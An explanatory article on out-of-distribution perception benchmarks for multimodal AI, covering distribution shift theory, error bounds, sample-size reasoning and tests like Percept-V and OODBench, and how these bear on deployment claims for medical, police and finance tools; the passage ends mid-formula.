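# Out-of-distribution perception tests and deployment claims for multimodal AI in medicine, law and finance

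## Out-of-distribution tests and deployment claims: the basic ideas

Out-of-distribution (OOD) perception tests measure how well an AI system reads images unlike those it learned from. Researchers build them by distorting ordinary pictures, photographing familiar objects from odd angles, or gathering images from a hospital, camera or archive that was not used to develop the system. The questions, such as which way a dog is facing or what number is in the third row, can be answered from the image with little knowledge or reasoning, so a wrong answer suggests that the system misread the image. These tests are relevant to the claims companies make about how well the multimodal systems they sell, which take in images as well as text, work in medicine, policing and finance.

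In an invented example from medicine, a manufacturer claims that its software detects a collapsed lung on adult chest X-rays with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a system detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. A hospital could disprove the claim by running the software on its own adult X-rays, using diagnoses settled by later CT scans, and finding that it misses clearly more than 5 in 100 collapsed lungs or flags clearly more than 10 in 100 of the other patients. Even if the claim is true, how far a doctor can trust an alarm also depends on how common the condition is. If 40 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, software that meets the claim finds 38 of them and raises 96 false alarms, so 28% of its alarms are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 have the condition, 70% are correct.

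A vendor tells a police force that its face matcher ranks the right person first in nine out of ten searches using stills from a shop camera. The claim covers only people in the database, so it could be tested with stills of volunteers whose photographs are in it. When the person in the still is not in the database, any name the system returns is wrong, and a detective also needs to know how often that happens.

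The last claim is that a tool extracts revenue, profit and debt from scanned company accounts with fewer than one wrong figure in 1,000. To test this, two clerks could key in a random sample by hand and compare their figures with the tool's. They would need to check about 3,000 figures and find no errors to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Even that assumes errors are independent, which they probably aren't, since one crooked page can cause forty errors.

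Each of these is a deployment claim: a checkable statement that a system performs a stated task, at a stated level, under stated conditions. "Reads X-rays like a radiologist" is not one, because nobody could say which result would refute it. The conditions should match the product's intended use, meaning the task, users, inputs and circumstances for which the maker offers it. (Regulators and courts have their own tests for such statements.)

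A gate is a rule, fixed before testing, that sets which results allow, narrow or block a claim. For the X-ray software, the rule might be that the maker drops portable machines from the intended use if sensitivity on their images falls below 90%. The rule is fixed early because someone who picks the threshold afterwards can find almost any result acceptable. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, similarly hoped that a standard test set would stop researchers from changing the criteria or selecting only favourable results.

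### Scores, performance and benefit

People often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The first is about how a system performs on one fixed set of images, which is what a benchmark score measures. The second is about how well it performs in its intended use, with the images, staff and procedures of the places where it will work. The third is about benefit, meaning how the system's use later affects the patient, the suspect or the investor.

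Suppose the X-ray software detects 95% of the collapsed lungs in a public collection but misses one in five among the hospital's sickest patients, who are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. The 95% score was accurate for the collection, but the hospital can't rely on it. Or suppose the software also detects 95% on the ward, where radiologists were already catching the same cases within the hour. The performance claim is then true, but patients don't benefit. Face matching also raises the question of whose benefit counts, since a matcher can speed up police investigations and also lead officers to detain someone it wrongly matched.

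The inference is also unreliable in the other direction. Software with middling sensitivity may help patients if it finds the cases that tired doctors miss.

A tester needs only the image files and the correct answers to establish a score. Whether the test measures the ability it is said to measure, which psychologists call construct validity, is a separate question. A claim about performance requires external validation, which means testing on data from a site or source that played no part in development. To show benefit, someone has to compare outcomes with and without the system. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues concluded in *ObjectNet*, a 2019 paper introducing a test set of household objects, that dataset results were of limited use in predicting how well systems would do on users' own unrelated tasks. Predicting performance in use from a test score looks no easier for X-rays or balance sheets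 than for household objects.

### How a vision-language model turns an image into text

Many of the newer products use a vision-language model, which turns an image into internal features and answers in text. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes the common design as a vision model and a language model, each trained separately beforehand and connected by an adapter. The combined model processes an image roughly as follows.

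1. Software resizes the image to the dimensions the vision model accepts. One widely used version takes 224 by 224 pixels. A chest X-ray can run to more than 2,000 pixels a side, so a hairline detail may vanish here.
2. The vision model, or encoder, cuts the image into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each. These numbers are the features.
3. The adapter converts the features into the format in which the language model receives words.
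4. The language model takes the converted features together with the user's question and produces an answer, one piece of text at a time.

Newer systems vary the recipe, for instance by accepting larger images or by training the parts together. But pixels still have to become features before text comes out, and anything lost on the way is lost to all the later steps. If a smudged 3 and a smudged 8 produce almost the same features, the language model has little to go on except which digit would be plausible in that column. The answer will read as fluently as a correct one. (A typical face matcher has no language stage. It compares the features of two faces and reports how similar they are.)

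*Eyes Wide Shut?* tested this kind of failure directly, using CLIP, an encoder that learned by matching pictures to captions and that many open models had adopted. The paper searched large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", images that CLIP encoded almost identically (a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the two lists of numbers point the same way) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, encoded differently (below 0.6). It used 150 of these pairs to write 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and a system scored only if it got both questions in a pair right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the systems available in late 2023, all but GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing.

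Those scores are now out of date, but the mechanism is still worth knowing. The evidence for it is decent but indirect. Across nine kinds of visual detail, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, two open models built on CLIP tended to do badly where CLIP did badly, with a correlation above 0.7. That correlation is uncertain because it rests on only nine points. Similar features also aren't identical, so a better adapter might still recover some of the difference between them.

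### Ways in which new images can differ

A model's training distribution is the population of images x and correct answers y that its training examples came from. A test is out-of-distribution when its pairs of x and y come from a different population, which can happen in several ways.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The images, P(x) | The correct answer for a given image, P(y given x) | A hospital buys a scanner with harsher contrast |
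| Subpopulation shift | The proportions in which kinds of case occur | The kinds of case | Police run a matcher mostly on teenagers, who were rare in its training photographs |
| Semantic shift | The categories, because new ones appear | Often the look of the images | An X-ray shows an implant of a type that no training image contained |
| Concept shift | The rule linking image to answer | Possibly the images | A new accounting rule changes what counts as debt on the same page |

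*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, formally defines covariate and semantic shift. Its strict definition of semantic shift requires that the training and test data share no categories. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, instead applies the term to a change in some hidden nuisance or instruction. Older research on detecting unfamiliar inputs mostly used "semantic shift" to mean new categories.

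*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice, gives the standard account of subpopulation shift. It treats the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or user groups, each with its own weight. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training and only the weights differ. In domain generalization, the test domains are entirely new, as when a model trained on data from four hospitals is tested at a fifth. Average accuracy can hide large differences between domains. In the paper's example of classifying land use from satellite images, accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa.

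Zhao warns that the label "covariate shift" is useful only if the correct answer stays the same, and artificial distortion puts that in doubt. If an X-ray is blurred enough, no reader can find the fracture, even though the image is still labelled "fracture". In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) checked for this problem in their own set of heavily distorted photographs by training a model on the distortions. The model's accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the hardest type, pictures covered in stickers, and reached between 80.6% and 97.8% on the other five types. The distorted pictures therefore still contained at least enough information for the model to reach those accuracies.

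Some of the worst failures under shift come from a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the test data but is not the evidence the task is about. Zhao's toy model has a core feature that always determines the answer and a spurious feature that agrees with it at a rate p, which varies from place to place. Suppose that in the development hospital most X-rays with a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it, and that drain and diagnosis agree in 95% of images. Software that detects only the drain scores 95% there, even on new images, so ordinary testing doesn't expose the shortcut. If an emergency department uses the software before treatment, patients with a newly collapsed lung don't have a drain yet. The software misses them all, and its sensitivity falls from near the claimed level to zero.

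### The first OOD image benchmarks

The main test designs predate general vision-language models, and researchers first applied them to image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, at five levels of severity to the validation photographs of ImageNet, the field's standard collection. Models were not supposed to be trained on these corruptions. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, but corruption raised its error by about as much as it raised AlexNet's. The same year, Barbu and colleagues paid crowd workers to photograph objects in their homes with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. This removed cues such as a kitchen behind a teapot, and performance on the resulting 50,000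 images was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks. WILDS followed in 2020 with ten datasets containing changes that occur in practice. In one, a model identified tumours in slides of lymph-node tissue with 93.2% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 70.3% at a new hospital.

The tumour result seems the closest of these to a deployment claim, but Koh and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, they included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop in performance, and they list real shifts that didn't, including one across locations in driving images. WILDS therefore shows that a change of site can cause a large drop, but it can't show how often this happens. Second, the 93.2% and the 70.3% come from different slides, and the new hospital's slides might be harder. A cleaner comparison keeps the test images fixed and trains another model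 partly on data from the new site. They did this for the satellite images, where worst-region accuracy was 48.6% with such data and 32.3% without.

Koh and colleagues also stress that robustness to one shift does not necessarily carry over to another. They cite work in which models handled corrupted images well but performed poorly on a new dataset, and another case in which a method that helped on a standard vision dataset hurt performance on satellite images. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well at a new hospital.

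### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to establish for closed models

The out-of-distribution label was easy to justify for the classifiers of 2019 because their training set, ImageNet, was open to inspection and contained few snowstorms. Vision-language models learn from enormous collections of images and text. Lin and colleagues point out that the makers of most mainstream models either keep everything closed or release only the model's parameters. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a given test lies outside the training data.

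Li and colleagues searched LAION, a public collection of web images, for pictures resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found them. If a model trained on LAION copes well with blur, its score doesn't show whether it has become robust or has just seen many blurred photographs in training. They therefore built six stranger distortions and offered three kinds of evidence that these were further from LAION's images: the search by eye, the same models' much lower accuracy on them, and a statistical distance between sets of image features (about 70 from LAION, against about 40 for ImageNet-C).

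None of the three methods can establish whether a test is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a closed model. The search and the distance measure both require the training images. Measuring accuracy requires only the model, but a test can be hard for reasons other than novelty, and high accuracy is just as ambiguous. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on Li and colleagues' own distortions, which they take as a sign of real progress on unexpected input, but that interpretation depends on the distortions being new to the models. Lin and colleagues instead define OOD by how weakly a model has learned an object's meaning, whether or not the object was in the data. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that anyone could trace copies in other people's training sets by reverse image search, but this works only on collections that someone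 can search.

A hospital archive that has never been online is very unlikely to have been in a closed model's training data, and accounts filed last week can't have been in the training data of a model released last year. Images from these sources are unseen, but they aren't necessarily out-of-distribution. A new X-ray from a common scanner may look just like thousands of public ones. Unseen images may still be enough to support a deployment claim. A hospital can use its own X-rays to measure whether the software finds collapsed lungs in its patients, without having to show how much those X-rays differ from the training data. However, the result may not hold for a different scanner that the hospital plans to buy next year.

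## What a test outside the training data can prove in principle

A hospital that has measured its software's error rate on one scanner would like to know how far the rate could move on another. There is a general answer when each case counts as 1 if the software gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let P be the population of images and correct answers that the hospital tested, and Q the population it will meet on the new scanner. Then

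|error on Q − error on P| ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and under Q. The proof is short. "The software gets this case wrong" is an event, so its probability can't change by more than the largest change there is. With an error rate of 6% on the old scanner and a distance of 0.3, the error rate on the new one is at most 36%.

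For images, the distance is usually too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose the new scanner prints a small logo in the corner of every X-ray. The event "this image has a logo" has probability 0 under P and 1 under Q, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error rate from 0 to 100%, even though the logo may not affect the software at all. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) object more generally that the distance covers every possible event, when only those on which a classifier might err matter. They add that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

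### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David and colleagues therefore measure the difference between two populations through the classifiers themselves. Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration. For every pair h and h′ in H, compare how often the two disagree on old images with how often they disagree on new ones. The divergence d is twice the largest such difference, and a logo affects it only if some classifiers in H react to logos. The bound for a classifier h is

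error on new ≤ error on old + ½d + λ,

where λ is the lowest total, old error plus new error, that any single classifier in H can achieve.

Suppose the software errs on 5% of old images, and the best single classifier errs on 1% of old images and 3% of new ones. Suppose also that the rate at which any two classifiers disagree changes by at most 10 percentage points between old and new images. On old images, the software and the best classifier disagree at most 5 + 1 = 6% of the time, because their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their errors. On new images, they therefore disagree at most 16% of the time. The software's error on new images can't exceed that rate plus the best classifier's 3% error, so it is at most 19%.

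The λ term covers concept shift. If the accounting rule for debt changes between two years, no single classifier is accurate for both, so λ is large no matter how similar the pages look.

The bound is hard to turn into a useful number. A tester can estimate a closely related divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. Neural networks can identify which dataset an image came from with high accuracy, as Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, so the estimate can be large. Estimating λ usually requires some labelled data from the new population, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), and a hospital with enough labelled X-rays to do that could measure the software's error directly.

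Estimating d from samples adds a penalty to the bound. With m unlabelled images from each population, the penalty is 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where v (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the classifiers in H are and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For v = 1,000, 100,000 images from each population and 95% confidence, the penalty is 1.98. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound this large rules nothing out. The penalty grows with v, which is far above 1,000 for a modern network.

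Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, call bounds of this family "often vacuous in practice" and refine an alternative that applies to one given classifier. This method trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on old images and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones, then uses the disagreement to estimate the worst case. Their refinement discounts disagreement on new images that resemble old ones, which tightened the bounds on several real datasets. But the usable version makes two assumptions that unlabelled images can't confirm. It assumes that the same labelling rule applies to old and new images, which lets it set λ to zero, and that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's.

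### Reweighting and its coverage requirement

If the correct answer for a given image stays the same, a tester may be able to estimate the new error rate directly by reweighting the old results:

error on Q = average over P of w(x) × error(x), with w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of image x in the tested population and the intended population. A kind of image that is twice as common in the intended population as in the tested one gets a weight of two.

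Nobody can estimate how common every possible X-ray image is, so in practice testers would weight results by recorded traits such as the type of machine. Imagine a test on 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung. The software missed 3% of the 900 who had upright X-rays and 20% of the 100 who had portable ones. Its overall miss rate was 4.7%, which just meets a claim of 95% sensitivity. At a second hospital, 40% of such patients have portable X-rays. Weighting the upright results by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and the portable results by 0.4/0.1 = 4 gives an expected miss rate of 9.8%, so the same software does not meet the claim there.

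Because each portable case counts four times, that estimate from 1,000 patients is only about as precise as one from 500 unweighted patients. It also assumes that portable X-rays at the second hospital resemble those at the first.

The formula divides by p(x), so it fails when a kind of case that occurs in use is missing from the tested data. Zhao proves that no method can get around this using data from the tested population alone. Suppose the test included no children, who make up 5% of the second hospital's patients with collapsed lungs. The software could miss all of the children's collapsed lungs or none, and the test data would be the same. If the miss rate among adults is 9.8%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 9.3% to 14.3%, and the hospital can narrow that range only by testing on children. Testing very few children would help little, because a single child among the 1,000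 tested patients would have a weight of 50.

### What failures and passes can establish

A single failure is enough to refute some claims. If a vendor says its tool correctly reads every legible page of company accounts, one misread page proves the claim false, provided the page is legible and within the stated scope and the answer key is right. The failure should also be reproducible, because a language model whose output is partly random may give a wrong answer once and never again.

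A single failure can't refute a claim of fewer than one wrong figure in 1,000, because the claim allows for some failures. To refute a claim about an average, the tester also needs to know how common the failing inputs are. Suppose software misses 60% of collapsed lungs on portable X-rays, and those X-rays account for 10% of collapsed lungs in the intended use. It then misses at least 6% overall, so it can't have 95% sensitivity even if it is perfect on every other image.

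A perfect score on images chosen for their difficulty doesn't estimate a tool's error rate in use. Suppose a tool reads 300 creased and faint pages without a mistake. A tester picked those pages because they looked difficult, so they aren't a random sample of what customers scan. The result implies that the tool can read ordinary pages only if the chosen pages are at least as hard *for this tool* as everything it will meet, and people are poor judges of what is hard for a machine. The questions in *Eyes Wide Shut?* are easy for people, but most of the systems of 2023 did badly on them. The questions also targeted the weaknesses of CLIP, so they may not be especially hard for a system with a different encoder. Because they weren't drawn at random from real use either, a score of 25% on them doesn't mean that a system will be wrong three times in four at work.

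A run of successes does limit the error rate when the cases are independent random draws from the intended use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n such cases all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n large enough for this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative. For a failure rate of 10%, the minimum number of cases is −2.996/−0.1054 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29. Allowing one failure raises the required number by more than half.

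| Reliability supported at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If a system passes 299 test cases without a failure, the test supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails less than 1% of the time. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 cases in at most 5% of such tests. It doesn't mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true.

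A system with a true reliability of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure, so an honest vendor who wants to pass needs either a better system or a larger sample with some failures allowed. Testing on rare conditions also requires screening many more patients. If 40 in 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, finding 299 cases means screening about 7,500 patients.

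Such a test is fairly easy to misuse. If a vendor tests five versions of its software, each with a 1% failure rate, on separate samples of 299 cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. Publishing only that result would be misleading, as would treating figures from the same scanned page as independent cases. The tester would do better to sample pages, or even whole sets of accounts, and state the claim in those units.

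### Accuracy on the line

In theory, accuracy on familiar images puts little limit on accuracy elsewhere, but experiments have often found a much closer relation. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and scored each on a familiar test set and an unfamiliar one. They plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For many pairs of test sets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line.

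The fit was closest where researchers had rebuilt an existing test set from new photographs. For one such copy of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the line relating models' scores on the original and new tests accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, each scored on the region where it did worst, the line accounted for 98.4%. Training a model for longer or on more of the same data moved it along the line but did not shift the line.

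The models still lost accuracy on unfamiliar images, but the loss was predictable. In a hypothetical case where every model's accuracy fell by 0.5 on the probit scale, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar images would have 87% on the new ones, and one with 99% would have 97%. A buyer choosing between the two could reasonably prefer the second without testing either in their own setting.

The line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on unfamiliar ones is more useful for choosing a model than for checking a claim about it. Miller and colleagues needed correct answers for the unfamiliar images to draw the line, and anyone who has such answers for the intended use can test the product directly. Models pre-trained on other data also sometimes followed a different line. On wildlife camera photographs, the line for pre-trained models had a fit of 88%, compared with 54% for models trained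 from scratch. Vision-language models are pre-trained on vast and mostly undisclosed datasets, so a line fitted to other models may not apply to them.

Miller and colleagues also found the relation weak for some artificial corruptions, notably random (Gaussian) noise, and for the tumour slides in *WILDS*. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs of each model didn't remove the spread. Strong data augmentation, meaning training on altered copies of the images, reduced it considerably.

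Wrong labels in the training data can even reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had planted a misleading link between region and label and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and remained positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

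They argue that a network memorises wrong labels by using features irrelevant to the task. Those features do little harm on familiar images, but a shift that changes them can overturn correct answers. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that under certain conditions the chance of such a reversal is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. In their simulations, more data with noisy labels raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on unfamiliar data. A corruption rate of one half is extreme, and the reversal also required the planted link, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen but not that it is common. Still, a vendor can't assume that a larger training set will fix the problem.

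Tan and colleagues studied changes in provenance, the link between a record's source and its label. In one example, a clinic supplies notes selected because they mention drug abuse, so a model learns to associate that clinic's style with drug abuse. When the clinic later sends ordinary notes, the model overestimates the likelihood of drug abuse. In their experiments, they trained text classifiers on data in which one source had about four times the other's rate of positive labels, then tested them with the imbalance reversed. Accuracy for the worst-served group on data like the training set didn't predict accuracy for the worst-served group after the reversal.

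This evidence is narrower than that of Miller and colleagues because it comes from text, including clinical notes, and compares five training runs of the same method. Those runs may have differed too little in accuracy on familiar data to reveal a relation. For testers, the strength of the link between source and label was a more useful predictor. When Tan and colleagues varied it step by step, it accounted for 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three main datasets. Anyone with labelled cases from two hospitals could resample them in the same way to see how quickly an X-ray model's accuracy falls as the link changes.

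### Predicting performance without labels

Getting correct answers takes time and work, since someone has to key in the accounts or wait for the CT scan. Researchers have therefore tried to predict accuracy on new images from the images and the model's outputs alone. Whether such a method works depends on the kind of shift. If the same images could have different correct answers in two places, the method would predict the same accuracy for both and be wrong about at least one.

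*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods on 29 test sets, using 1,444 trained models. One method sets a threshold on the model's confidence and takes the share of new images above it as the predicted accuracy. Another measures how often different models agree. For each test set, Yu and colleagues scored how well each method ranked the models, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation to the correct order and −1 for a complete reversal. They called a method effective if it scored above 0.7.

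| Test set | What differs from the familiar data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | Artificial corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital supplying tumour slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
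| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods do well on artificial corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. The results for NICO++ and the most severe version of ImageNet-C don't fit this division neatly, but the two medical rows are discouraging for anyone hoping to approve software for a new hospital without labelling any data. On the tumour slides, models whose answers agreed most with the others' tended to be worse.

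The test set from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, was the subgroup on which models typically do worst, so it doesn't represent a move to another hospital. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident on such groups because they have learned a shortcut, here one connected with sex or race. Part of the failure may come from the design, because some of the methods compare the mix of a model's answers with the mix of correct answers in familiar data. In a group where everyone is ill, a model that correctly classifies everyone as ill departs furthest from the familiar mix, so such a method would rate it lower. The two methods of this type scored −0.79 and −0.85.

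Even a perfect ranking of models wouldn't show whether the best one misses 2% of cases or 20%. Some methods estimate accuracy, but Mishra and Liu warn that these estimates are often too high, especially under large distribution shifts, when a buyer most needs them to be right.

### Construct validity: the missing premise

Suppose a system correctly answers 98% of a large set of questions about which way animals in photographs are facing, and its maker concludes that it can tell the left lung from the right on a chest X-ray. Testing it on more photographs would make the 98% more precise but wouldn't support that conclusion. The conclusion also requires that the questions measure an ability to perceive orientation, which is a matter of construct validity, and that the system uses the same ability on X-rays.

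A test score may not show what a system perceived. In a test of which way animals face, a system could score well by usually answering "left" if most of the animals face left. A system with a low score may have seen the animal correctly but taken "left" to mean the animal's own left. Radiographers often place a letter L or R at the edge of an X-ray image. A system that reads the letter can name the side without perceiving the anatomy, and it may fail when the letter is missing.

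A maker can gather evidence for these premises by mirroring the photographs and checking that the answers reverse, or by removing the letter from the X-rays and checking whether the system still identifies the correct side. It could also compare many systems' scores on the perception test with their measured error rates on the clinical task, much as Miller and colleagues compared scores on two test sets. A strong relation would support using the test to choose between systems. It would be weaker evidence about a new system built differently, which might reach the same score by a different method.

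Testing the software on a random sample of the hospital's own X-rays avoids most of this argument, because the test then involves the same task as the claim. The answer key still has to record the right thing. If it records what an earlier radiologist wrote, the score measures agreement with that radiologist, and software that finds a collapsed lung the radiologist missed loses a point.

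## Controlled experiments with purpose-built images

Software that misses a collapsed lung on a hospital X-ray may have misread the image, lacked the medical knowledge or misunderstood the question, and the error rate doesn't show which. Researchers who want to isolate misreading often write a program to draw simple images, such as seven circles on a white background. Counting the circles takes no specialist training, and the researchers know the correct answer because they wrote the program.

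### How researchers build a perception suite

Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025) followed this approach closely in *The Percept-V Challenge*. Their suite, Percept-V, has 6,000 images in 30 domains, such as counting circles, solving a maze and matching a shape to its shadow. They began by choosing which abilities to test, and took these from TVPS-4, a test of seven visual skills in people. Some of their tasks match the human test only loosely. In TVPS-4, "visual memory" means recalling a picture after it is removed, but in Percept-V the picture stays in the model's input throughout. Ghosh and colleagues accept that their version is closer to scanning and copying.

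Each domain has its own program, which places simple shapes at random and computes the correct answer as it draws. This avoids labelling mistakes and lets testers control the difficulty. Each domain has 20 sizes, with ten images at each size. In the counting domain, the size is the number of circles. Plotting accuracy against size shows where a model starts to fail, which an average over all 200 images would hide.

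A model's low score is hard to interpret until people have taken the same test, because the pictures might be illegible or the instructions unclear. Ghosh and colleagues gave a random selection of questions to 16 college students. In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 16 adults answer all 388 questions. They also tried to keep models from relying on language. They discarded pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two reviewers agreed on the answer and on how to reach it largely from the image.

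The last precaution is to keep the test items private, since a developer may train a model on anything that is online. Both groups published theirs, but anyone with the drawing programs can generate new images and keep them secret. BabyVision's images are harder to replace because Chen and colleagues collected them from the web. They started with about 100 examples, searched for similar pictures, and narrowed some 4,000 candidates to 388. Some of those may have been in training data before the benchmark existed.

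### What the models got wrong

The best of the eight models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, answered 66.9% of Percept-V correctly, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5-mini and 31.7% for GPT-4o. On the questions given to the students, the students scored more than 26 points above the closest model. The gap was especially wide on the task of listing the colours present, where the students got 90% right and the best model got 6.7%. Performance was also very uneven. Gemma counted circles perfectly at every size but gave the right answer for only 16.5% of pictures with layered shapes.

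Low image resolution doesn't seem to explain the errors. Doubling the resolution raised GPT-5-mini's average by less than a point, while halving it lowered the average by nearly 14 points.

Accuracy fell as the pictures grew more crowded, but part of the drop may be due to longer answers. In eight domains, the answer is a list that gets longer with the size of the problem. If one wrong entry makes the whole list wrong, a model that reads each object correctly 95% of the time, however crowded the picture, would get 77% of five-object lists right and 36% of 20-object lists.

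On BabyVision, adults scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and the second best, GPT-5.2, scored 34.4%. The questions cover 22 kinds of task, from spotting the odd one out to following a line through a tangle. When following a line, models often switched to the wrong one at a crossing. In one line-following task, Gemini scored 83.3% and most of the other models scored zero. Adults made no mistakes when counting stacked blocks, but Gemini counted them correctly only 20.5% of the time.

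Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of these questions to 80 children. Gemini was the only model that consistently outscored the three-year-olds, and it trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points. That gap is about four questions, and all the children came from one school, so the comparison is too rough to assign a model a developmental age.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, chose images that are easy to check by eye but hard to describe in words. Their Turing Eye Test has 150 pictures in which small scenes form letters, 150 of characters bent and tilted in three dimensions, 150 colour-dot plates like those used to test for colour blindness, and 40 in which several Chinese characters are fused into one. They gave each of 15 models 32 attempts at each picture. Even when they counted a picture as solved if any attempt was right, no model averaged above 0.4%.

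These scores are too close to zero to rank the models, and they may have a fairly simple cause. Accuracy rose when Gao and colleagues shrank the hidden-text pictures. The letters are meant to be seen at a reduced scale, and stepping back from a picture has much the same effect as shrinking it. Part of the failure therefore came from the scale at which the model received the picture, which a developer could change more easily than the model itself. Gao and colleagues instead take the improvement as a sign that models rely on coarse meaning at the expense of fine detail.

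*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on illusions and pictures that defy expectation, such as a hand with six fingers. Its test suite, VIA-Bench, has 1,004 multiple-choice questions, some about images from the Turing Eye Test. People averaged 93.30%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.23%. People got 86% of the colour-illusion questions right, some of which require reading a number hidden in a pattern, so such images are generally legible. On anomalies such as the extra finger, Gemini scored about 44% and people 87%. This category seems the most relevant to medicine, because radiologists have to report the anatomy in the image even when it is unusual.

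Scores on other parts of VIA-Bench depend less purely on perception. A motion illusion is a still picture that appears to move, and a language model that received no images scored 87.95% on these questions, presumably because it could safely guess that a picture isn't moving. The human scores also reflect some reasoning, since an illusion can fool people at first glance.

The method of marking can matter as much as the choice of model. Hou and colleagues marked each answer with both a program that looked for the chosen letter and a language model acting as judge. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.87% on motion illusions with the program and 99.36% with the judge. Its overall score of 69.23% averages the two methods, and its overall score with the judge alone is 73.7%. In Percept-V, a small DeepSeek model broke the required format in about 60% of its answers to some types of question. Badly formatted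 answers aren't evidence that a model misread the picture, though a buyer may well object to them.

### OODBench: selecting photographs by computer

Drawn shapes look little like a street or a hospital ward. For OODBench, Lin and colleagues instead selected photographs with labelled objects from four public collections, two of general scenes and two of driving. They worked with pairs of image and label, such as a photograph of a kitchen and the word "cup".

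1. CLIP and BLIP-2, another model trained to match pictures with text, scored how well each label fitted the image.
2. The procedure flagged a pair if its score fell below a threshold, or if some other label scored higher for the same image.
3. Pairs that both models flagged went into a hard set, and pairs that only one flagged went into an easier set. After random thinning, these sets held about 18,000 and 22,000 yes-or-no questions.
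4. People checked samples of the flagged pairs against the intended definition.
5. Each tested model had to answer whether the image contained a cup and also whether it did *not* contain one, so a habit of saying yes gained nothing.

The matching score is meant to measure how strongly an image and a label are linked. For an ideally trained matching model, Lin and colleagues derive

S(x, c) = τ · log[p(x, c) / (p(x)p(c))] + b(x),

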